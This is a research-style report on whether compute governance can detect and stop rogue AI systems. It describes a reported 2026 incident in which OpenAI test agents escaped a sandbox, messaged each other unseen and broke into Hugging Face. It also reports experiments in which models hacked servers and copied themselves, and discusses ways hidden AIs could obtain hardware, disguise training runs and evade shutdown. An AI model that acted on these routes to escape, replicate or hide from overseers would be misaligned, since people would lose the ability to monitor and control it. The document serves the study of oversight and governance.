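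**Financial investigation.** Banks look for customers who divide a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Kryś and colleagues call the equivalent with computing power "compute structuring". Authorities could look for it in the same way, by auditing organizations that seem to have made undisclosed purchases of chips or server space. Rahman thinks authorities would easily notice a private company spending $441 million or more on AI hardware. A $1.6 million purchase of four H100 servers is much less noticeable.

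Scher and colleagues judge that satellites and electricity records would not help detect clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer. For clusters of 16 to 100, they rely mainly on mandatory reporting, black-market monitoring and, within a country, sting operations and payments to owners who hand over their chips. They would monitor all clusters above 10,000 from the first day of the treaty, but expect registering the smallest clusters to take two years.

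More efficient training makes all of these measures less reliable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. This is one reason their treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. In Rahman's model, the hardware needed would then shrink from 4,706 sites costing $3.8 billion to two sites costing $1.6 million.

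## What hardware could a rogue AI obtain and run on?

A rogue AI could keep running on very little hardware. Three servers with eight H100s each can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest downloadable model, and one gaming GPU can hold a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits.

Whether an AI needs hardware of its own depends on where its weights are. An agent can break into other people's computers while its model still runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can then stop it by shutting the model down. If a copy of the weights is running somewhere else, someone has to find that copy before it can be shut down.

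### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the agents' hacking skills, and the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose model was responsible. Its investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

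Both companies describe agents acting outside their test environment, but neither reports that a model's weights left OpenAI's hardware. The model ran on OpenAI's chips and wrote commands for an isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox, to carry out. The agents found a way to make those commands reach machines outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI, they used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data, and they gained a foothold in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI doesn't say that any of these machines ran a copy of the model.

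That is why OpenAI could end the activity from its own side. It began stopping the test runs on July 19 and later deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights. These steps would not have affected a copy running elsewhere.

Some commentators think it is still unsettled whether the agents' weights got out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that between July 13 and 19 the agents gained full control of a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. Platformer, a technology newsletter, relays the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having copied their weights out after July 12, a period that METR's outside investigation didn't cover. A commentary called *…but have the weights left the server?* asks OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy got out, although it considers this unlikely.

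OpenAI's two announcements don't address the question directly, and the published accounts show only that agents escaped their test environment. Controlling a cluster that runs sandboxes doesn't by itself give an agent access to the weights, and a stolen copy would still need hardware to run on. If the research model were as large as Kimi K3, sending its files over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take three and a half hours.

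The incident also shows how long an owner can overlook what happens on its own machines. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on May 12. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the alert that led to the full investigation came only on July 19. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which was watching for intruders, detected the agents within days.

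### Models that copied themselves in tests

An open-weight model's weights are already public, so it doesn't have to escape from anyone, but it needs a machine to run on. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research tested whether models could get one by themselves. The group instructed each model to break into another computer, install a copy of a model there and start it. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

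| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, on one A100 | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, on two H100s | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The two closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model's instead. Counting refusals as failures greatly lowers some of these success rates. The 27-billion-parameter model refused 11 of 59 times and succeeded in 27 percent of all attempts. The 122-billion-parameter model refused more than half the time and succeeded in 7 percent.

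Some attempts failed after the model had already broken into the target. In 48 attempts, the 27-billion-parameter model took control of the target 28 times and transferred all the weights 27 times, but it got the copy running only 16 times. Setting up inference software is ordinary technical work, and newer models have been getting better at the whole task quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, while the version released nine months later succeeded in 81 percent.

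In a separate test, the 27-billion-parameter model copied itself along a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction at the start, and each new copy then copied itself to the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Every copy had the full weights, so shutting down the first machine would not have stopped the last copy.

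These conditions were much easier than those on the real internet. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, and the researchers had stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. They also told the model which machine to attack, and that machine always had a suitable chip. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with such chips. Only a small fraction of internet servers have these chips.

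The experiments measured whether models can copy themselves when told to, but don't estimate how often a model would try without being told. Air and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests even as models became much better at the individual steps.

A model on a hijacked server would also leave traces. Its weights, about 119 GB for the 122-billion-parameter model, have to be transferred to the server, where they fill memory that the owner paid for and probably wants to use. But AI companies routinely move large models between servers, so the transfer alone may not look suspicious. Air and colleagues found that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cited a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion.

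### Rented, owned and consumer hardware

A rogue AI with money could rent or buy machines instead of hijacking them, probably with human help. It could also try to run on many people's home computers. These options differ in what they can run and in who could stop the AI.

| | Rented cloud chips | Owned servers | Scattered consumer devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per machine | 640 GB (eight H100s) to 2,300 GB (eight B300s) | The same | Often 16 to 24 GB |
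| Links between machines | 50 GB/s per chip within a cluster, roughly 0.06 to 0.5 GB/s between sites | As fast as the owner installs, but usually far slower between sites | About 0.04 GB/s down and 0.009 GB/s up |
| Who can see the use | Cloud provider, payment company | Seller, landlord, technicians, power and internet companies | Each device's owner, internet provider |
| How to cut it off | Provider closes the account | Authorities find and seize the servers | Owners clean or unplug devices one at a time |

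**Rented chips** are the quickest hardware to obtain. Air and colleagues put the price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour and of two H100s at $5 to $8. At the H100 rate, the three servers needed for Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $60 to $96 an hour, or about $530,000 to $840,000 a year. Rented chips are also the quickest to lose, because a provider can switch them off within minutes once it knows which customer is using them for the rogue AI. A rogue AI's inference would look much like any small company's, so identity checks and payment records may be more useful than technical monitoring for finding that customer.

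If the AI **owned its servers**, no provider could close its account. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, buying the same three servers would cost $750,000, roughly as much as renting them for a year. Their electricity use would hardly reveal them. People are a bigger risk, because an AI without a robot body would need them to receive and install the servers and replace broken parts.

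**Consumer devices** suit small models best. At 4 bits per weight, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB, so each gaming card with 24 GB of memory could run its own copy. A typical American home connection could download it in about six minutes.

Splitting a large model over home computers makes it slow and unreliable. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 59 such cards. With a delay of 35 milliseconds per hop, each token would take about two seconds. If each computer were online 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 59 would be online together only 5 percent of the time, so the operation would need many spares. Large numbers of devices also provide less computing power than one might expect. Folding@home at its peak was only about as fast as 2,500 H100s.

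Data centres have vastly more computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 17 percent of which belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They count chips by owner, not by user, so their figures don't show what share is for rent. That share must be large, since Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all rent out chips.

A rogue AI could therefore keep running on a tiny share of the total. A thousandth of the chips would be enough to run roughly 840 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

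### Could anyone shut it out completely?

AI safety researchers argued about this on their forums in 2024. Segerie (2024) warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that too few people were discussing AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Segerie feared the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

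Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who made the twenty-server estimate for a 10-trillion-parameter model, defended the narrower claim that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Wijk pointed to the many untracked gaming cards and H100s around the world, which people could buy or rent with minimal identity checks. Even if the United States and its allies confiscated gaming cards, other countries might have looser rules. Many small, separate operations would also be hard to eliminate, as governments have found with insurgent groups and hacker networks.

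A skeptic in the debate replied that the more work rogue AIs do, the easier they are to detect and shut down. The skeptic accepted that it is hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but thought it relatively easy to stop it from spending that money on computing.

Others doubted the last step, because it would mean controlling who can buy or rent an ordinary eight-chip server. One participant had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without an identity check. In 2026, three such servers are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

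Part of the disagreement is about scale. Wijk didn't expect rogue AIs to get even 5 percent of the world's chips or to rival a well-funded company, and didn't claim that rogue AIs that could survive could also take over. The skeptic's argument is strong against an operation that keeps growing, since every new server adds a payment, a supplier and perhaps a technician who might report it. It is much weaker against an operation that stays at three servers, because its bills would look like a small AI company's.

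The two sides also assumed different political conditions. The skeptic thought that a world able to agree on a big slowdown in AI development could also agree to restrict rogue AIs severely. Another participant expected cutting them off completely to be considerably harder than the slowdown, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious slowdown effort 20 percent less likely to work. Nobody offered data for that figure. People designing stricter controls would have more to draw on now than in 2024, because researchers have since developed detailed proposals for chip registries.

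Wijk also suggested that if tests of these skills showed an AI clearly couldn't avoid being shut down, that would be fairly strong evidence that it posed no threat. Another participant objected that such an AI could still do serious damage with the access its developer gives it, and Wijk agreed that the argument covers only AIs operating independently. The Hugging Face incident supports the objection, since the agents did their damage while OpenAI's own servers ran the model.

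Wijk expected rogue AIs' position to worsen over time as manufacturers and governments handle new chips more carefully. The chips already in circulation would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. But they would have the same amount of memory, so 24 H100s that can run a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026 could still run it years later, as long as someone kept them powered and repaired.

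## Would self-improvement force a rogue AI into conspicuous hardware?

A rogue AI can keep running on three servers, but it may not be able to become much more capable there. This limit would follow from the compute chokepoint, the idea that authorities can watch or stop AI development because it depends on scarce, concentrated hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why compute matters so much to the leading companies: spending on it has reliably made models more capable, and it accounts for a large part of their costs. Applied to a rogue AI, the argument has four premises:

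1. To become more capable, the AI has to train.
2. Training a competitive model takes a large concentration of chips.
3. Somebody notices a concentration that large.
4. Authorities stop what they notice.

The argument needs all four, and it applies to an AI that has to find its own hardware. An AI that misuses its developer's cluster is constrained instead by the company's internal monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a tester placed inside Anthropic expected that monitoring to catch it within days or weeks.

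### Improving without pretraining

Pretraining a new model is the most compute-intensive way for an AI to become more capable. Some alternatives require no training, such as improving the scaffolding (the prompts, tools and software around a model). In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about AIs that copy themselves across the internet, scaffolding and fine-tuning are the only ways the rogue AIs of late 2026 can improve themselves. Some of them gather in online communities to work on AI development, but they remain well behind the leading companies.

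Fine-tuning is training, but it doesn't need a conspicuous cluster. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, which scattered machines can do, and one eight-chip server can hold everything needed to update a 32-billion-parameter model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers could avoid some long training runs by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining, though they consider it unclear how far this can go.

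An AI can also use more inference on each task. If it can check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it works, repeated attempts can make success likely even when a single attempt rarely succeeds. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that if dangerous capabilities took a great deal of inference, perhaps only large clusters that governments already monitor could supply it. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small deployments could together use as much compute as one frontier deployment without any of them being large enough to detect. Separate attempts at a task are well suited to small deployments because they don't have to communicate, while a single long chain of reasoning is harder to divide.

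The easiest way for a rogue AI to upgrade itself is to download somebody else's model. Sebastian Raschka, a language model engineer, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Raschka put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. It scored 337 on Raschka's index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Other open models had trailed by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) to 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) at release.

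A rogue AI with enough memory could therefore stay within a few months of the frontier without training anything, by switching to each new open model. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an analysis by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, that found open models about 4.4 months behind the frontier in September 2026. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index. The best that fit on one server was about 10 points below the top, and the best that fit on one GPU was 23 points below.

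This route also depends on developers continuing to release their weights. If they stopped, a rogue AI could keep the last model it had downloaded, since nobody can recall published weights, but it would have to make any further improvements itself.

### Would the new model share the old one's goals?

A rogue AI that replaces its weights with those of Kimi K3.1 Pro hands its servers, accounts and money to a different model instead of really improving itself. The new model may have different goals. The old model could leave it instructions or fine-tune it on the old model's outputs, but would have no reliable way to check whether this had worked.

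An AI that trains its own weights runs a similar risk, because its goals depend on the same weights as its skills. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, some AIs fine-tune themselves to get around their ethical constraints and accidentally develop harmful tendencies.

Researchers usually discuss this problem for AIs inside a company. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that the *Rogue Replication Timeline* branches from, a misaligned model called Agent-4 prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A rogue AI on a few servers would lack the tools and cluster that an AI doing research at a leading company would have for the attempt.

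An AI that cares about its goals might therefore decline an upgrade, but that may not restrain a whole population of AIs. Segerie, whose 2024 warning about self-copying AIs started the forum debate described earlier, argued in *Here is a little Q&A* that selection would favor the AIs that are best at surviving and spreading, whatever their original goals. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher and the main skeptic in that debate, called this kind of argument fairly weak. Segerie agreed that evolution is far slower than deliberate design, but expected the open-source community to do much of the designing by finding ways to shrink models and run them on scattered machines.

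Whether the original AI survives the upgrade may matter little to everyone else, since a more capable model is running on the hidden hardware either way. But the new model could be harmless, or even report the operation.

### What could hidden chips train?

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. For 10,000 chips, that gives:

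10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Splitting the run over many small sites wastes some of this. The table assumes a quarter remains, about what the model in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives for 101 sites of 16 chips each. The rent is based on the previous section's price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power | One cluster, 100 days | Scattered, 100 days | Rent | Known model closest to the scattered run |
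|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | $0.6–1 million | INTELLECT-1 (6 × 10^22) |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^23 FLOP | $6–10 million | Chinchilla (5.9 × 10^23) |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | $60–100 million | Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10^24) |

The one-quarter figure is probably too pessimistic for 100 chips, which would fill only seven sites, and probably too optimistic for 10,000, which would fill 625. In Rahman's model, only 15 percent of the compute remains when training is spread over 625 sites, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

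None of these runs is close to the frontier, so a rogue AI could not pretrain a competitive model on hidden chips. Training Grok 4 took 14 times as much compute as 10,000 chips could supply in one cluster, and almost 60 times as much as they could supply when scattered. By the earlier estimate, the largest runs may have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Finishing a run that size in 100 days takes about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of Colossus 2.

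A rogue AI using scattered chips could still train a model that was at the frontier a few years earlier, and better methods keep reducing the compute this takes. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A thousand scattered chips fall short of Grok 4's training compute by a factor of about 580. Better methods would close that gap in almost six years at the low rate and about a year and a half at the high one. Barnett warns that if such progress continued unchecked, a single consumer GPU might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, which would make restrictions on compute infeasible.

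### Compute for research

A rogue AI can copy better methods that others publish, but it might also try to invent its own. Barnett thinks models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress "through inference alone". Each efficiency gain would let the same chips run more copies of the AI, which could then look for further improvements.

Chan and colleagues describe this loop for a company with a very large stock of chips. Whether it speeds up or dies out depends on a quantity called r, which compares the growth in research labour with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

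A hidden population of AIs would start with far fewer researchers than a leading developer could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. If that developer has a few million H100-equivalents, each chip does the work of roughly one researcher. A rogue AI with a thousand chips could then do the work of about a thousand researchers if it used every chip for research, perhaps a fair fraction of a leading company's human research staff.

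Researchers also need chips for experiments, because testing most ideas about training requires training a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the compute that runs automated researchers from the compute used for experiments and training, and models only the first. A rogue AI would have to divide a small stock of chips among all of these uses and the work it did to earn money.

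Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In a standard formula, with equal weight on compute K and labour L, research output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

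Suppose labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays the same. Output rises about 30-fold if σ = 2, but only doubles if σ = 0.5. As σ approaches 0, the scarcer input determines output, so the extra labour adds nothing.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of their model. In the basic version, labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, σ was about 0, meaning that extra labour could not make up for a lack of compute. Their data on research compute and wages were limited, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may not show what works in a very large model, but researchers already extrapolate from small runs to large ones with some success.

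The pessimistic version matters less to a rogue AI with modest aims. If it can train only a Chinchilla-sized model, it needs methods that work at that size, and it can test them on small models. It would need frontier-scale experiments only to compete with frontier models.

Past discoveries often took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The experiments for the original transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which eight H100s at 40 percent utilization could do in three and a half hours. Those for FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, would take a little over two days on the same hardware. Nine of the 36 took almost no arithmetic,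 mostly because they were more efficient ways to get the same result, though testing such methods can require many chips at once.

These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and anything closed companies keep secret. They also come from researchers who had plenty of compute and little reason to economize. Barnett found that the arithmetic used per innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about twofold. If this growth continues, the typical innovation in 2028, excluding those that need almost no arithmetic, will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A rogue AI with 1,000 H100s would spend about a month on the experiments for one such innovation.

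### Would anyone notice?

Satellite images could reveal a cluster of 10,000 H100s that a rogue AI built for itself. If the AI rented the same chips instead, the images would show only an already known data centre, and the evidence would be in the provider's records.

Those records may look ordinary. Renting a thousand H100s costs $60,000 to $96,000 a day, which a well-funded startup might spend. If the same run were spread over ten providers, it would look like the work of ten smaller customers. Kryś and colleagues think data volumes and internet addresses could reveal the connection, but this would be difficult unless the providers shared information. The machines could also hide any regular pattern by synchronizing less often than necessary. According to *Beyond Training*, low-communication methods can make each machine's computing and network use indistinguishable from non-AI work.

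*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also discusses Mueller's objection that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. The objection is weaker for current hardware, since providers know which of their machines contain AI chips. But they would still have to distinguish a rogue AI's training run from the many legitimate ones on the same kind of chip.

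A rogue AI might find it harder to pay for rented chips than to disguise what it uses them for. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given four days, internet access and $5,000, and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four attempts. Later models may do better, but to rent a thousand chips, they would need to earn at least $60,000 a day.

A rogue AI could avoid paying for hardware by hacking into other people's computers. One participant in the forum debate suggested that rogue AIs might end up with more compute than the leading companies by taking over most of the internet. But few internet servers have AI chips, and the owners of large data centres would probably notice if thousands of expensive chips became unavailable to customers.

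The AI could avoid both satellites and cloud records by owning chips spread across many small buildings, but every building adds a chance of discovery. With 16 chips per site and the 1 percent yearly chance per site from the earlier example, the chance of discovery during a 100-day run would be about 2 percent for 100 chips, 16 percent for 1,000 and 82 percent for 10,000. The true rate might be lower for a rogue AI. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research pointed out in the debate that other AI projects need human employees, who make them easier to track.

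### Would authorities stop it in time?

Authorities would have to act before the run finished. If they seized the chips afterward, copies of the trained model might already be elsewhere. Barnett notes that the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours, and that nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone. Developers also save copies of the weights throughout training, so stopping a run halfway could still leave a usable, if weaker, model.

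A hundred days is a short time for an investigation. In the Hugging Face incident, 68 days passed between the agents' first messages to each other and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate fully. A rogue AI's chips might be in several countries, each with its own police and courts.

Some governments might not cooperate. Barnett thinks the rest of the world could manage a few such countries through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, but not if they held enough untracked chips. A fully peer-to-peer training network would be harder still to shut down, because it would have no operator for a government to order to stop. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no network was fully peer-to-peer yet, although some developers were aiming for it.

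The people who notice a rogue AI may also have reasons to leave it alone. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a cloud provider works out that a highly capable AI is probably renting its machines. Reporting it would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so the provider or one of its employees copies the model's weights and sells access to them. Governments in the story could end the outbreak by shutting down most data centres, but the economic cost is too high.

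In the debate under *Here is a little Q&A*, Segerie thought people might not even try to stop rogue AIs, because most AI development is beneficial and strict rules would hinder all of it. Ngo thought the response would depend on scale, because rogue AIs using millions of dollars of compute would in effect be large criminal organizations, which authorities have many ways to detect and suppress.

That applies more to large training runs than to small, scattered copies. Barnett cites a RAND report suggesting that even extreme measures against a dangerous AI that copies itself, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, might fail.

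### Improving while falling behind

Ngo's main objection was that to stay relevant, rogue AIs would have to improve as fast as the leading companies with far less compute, while evading attempts to shut them down. Ngo compared them to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. The programme could still be a problem, but a smaller one, and it would fall further behind over time.

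The growth rates given earlier show how this could work. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that everyone can use them. After three years, a hidden population with 1,000 chips could train a model as good as one that needed 27,000 chips at the start. A leading developer that also made its training runs five times larger each year would gain a factor of 15 annually, or almost 3,400 over the three years. The hidden AIs would be much more capable than before, but the developer's lead in compute would be 125 times as large.

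To keep the gap from growing, the hidden population would need 5,000 chips after one year, 25,000 after two and 125,000 after three. During the second year, the requirement would pass 10,000 chips, the point at which a single site starts to look unusual from above. Trying to keep up through its own training would therefore push a rogue AI towards conspicuous hardware, or towards hundreds and eventually thousands of small sites.

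Downloading open models changes this, because the AI then benefits from other developers' compute. It could stay a few months behind the frontier as long as the releases continued and its servers could hold the models. But everyone else could use the same models, and legitimate users would have enough chips to run far more copies.

A rogue AI can also be dangerous while it is less capable than the leading models. Chan and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so better models in legitimate hands may protect against weaker ones. Defense is slower in biology, because a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. An AI that could help design a dangerous virus might therefore cause great harm even if the leading companies had much better models.

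Whether a rogue AI falls behind also depends on whether the leading companies keep advancing. Greenblatt's main concern was that people might want to slow AI development because of its risks, and that rogue AIs could then overtake the companies. Wijk doubted that rogue AIs could compete with legitimate developers, but also made an exception for slowdowns.

Suppose a pause limited the largest training runs to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A thousand scattered chips can perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, so algorithms would have to become about 5,800 times more efficient to close the gap. That would take 21 years if efficiency improved by 50 percent a year, which is Rahman's assumption for a world with a treaty. It would take eight years at the threefold annual rate and about two at the 60-fold rate.

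That calculation is for an AI that trains a model from scratch. An AI that had downloaded the best open model just before the pause would start only a few months behind the paused companies, and might overtake them through reinforcement learning and better scaffolding. Ngo argued that a world able to pause AI development could also restrict rogue AIs. Greenblatt gave this argument about 60 percent odds, which was not enough to "feel totally fine about the situation".
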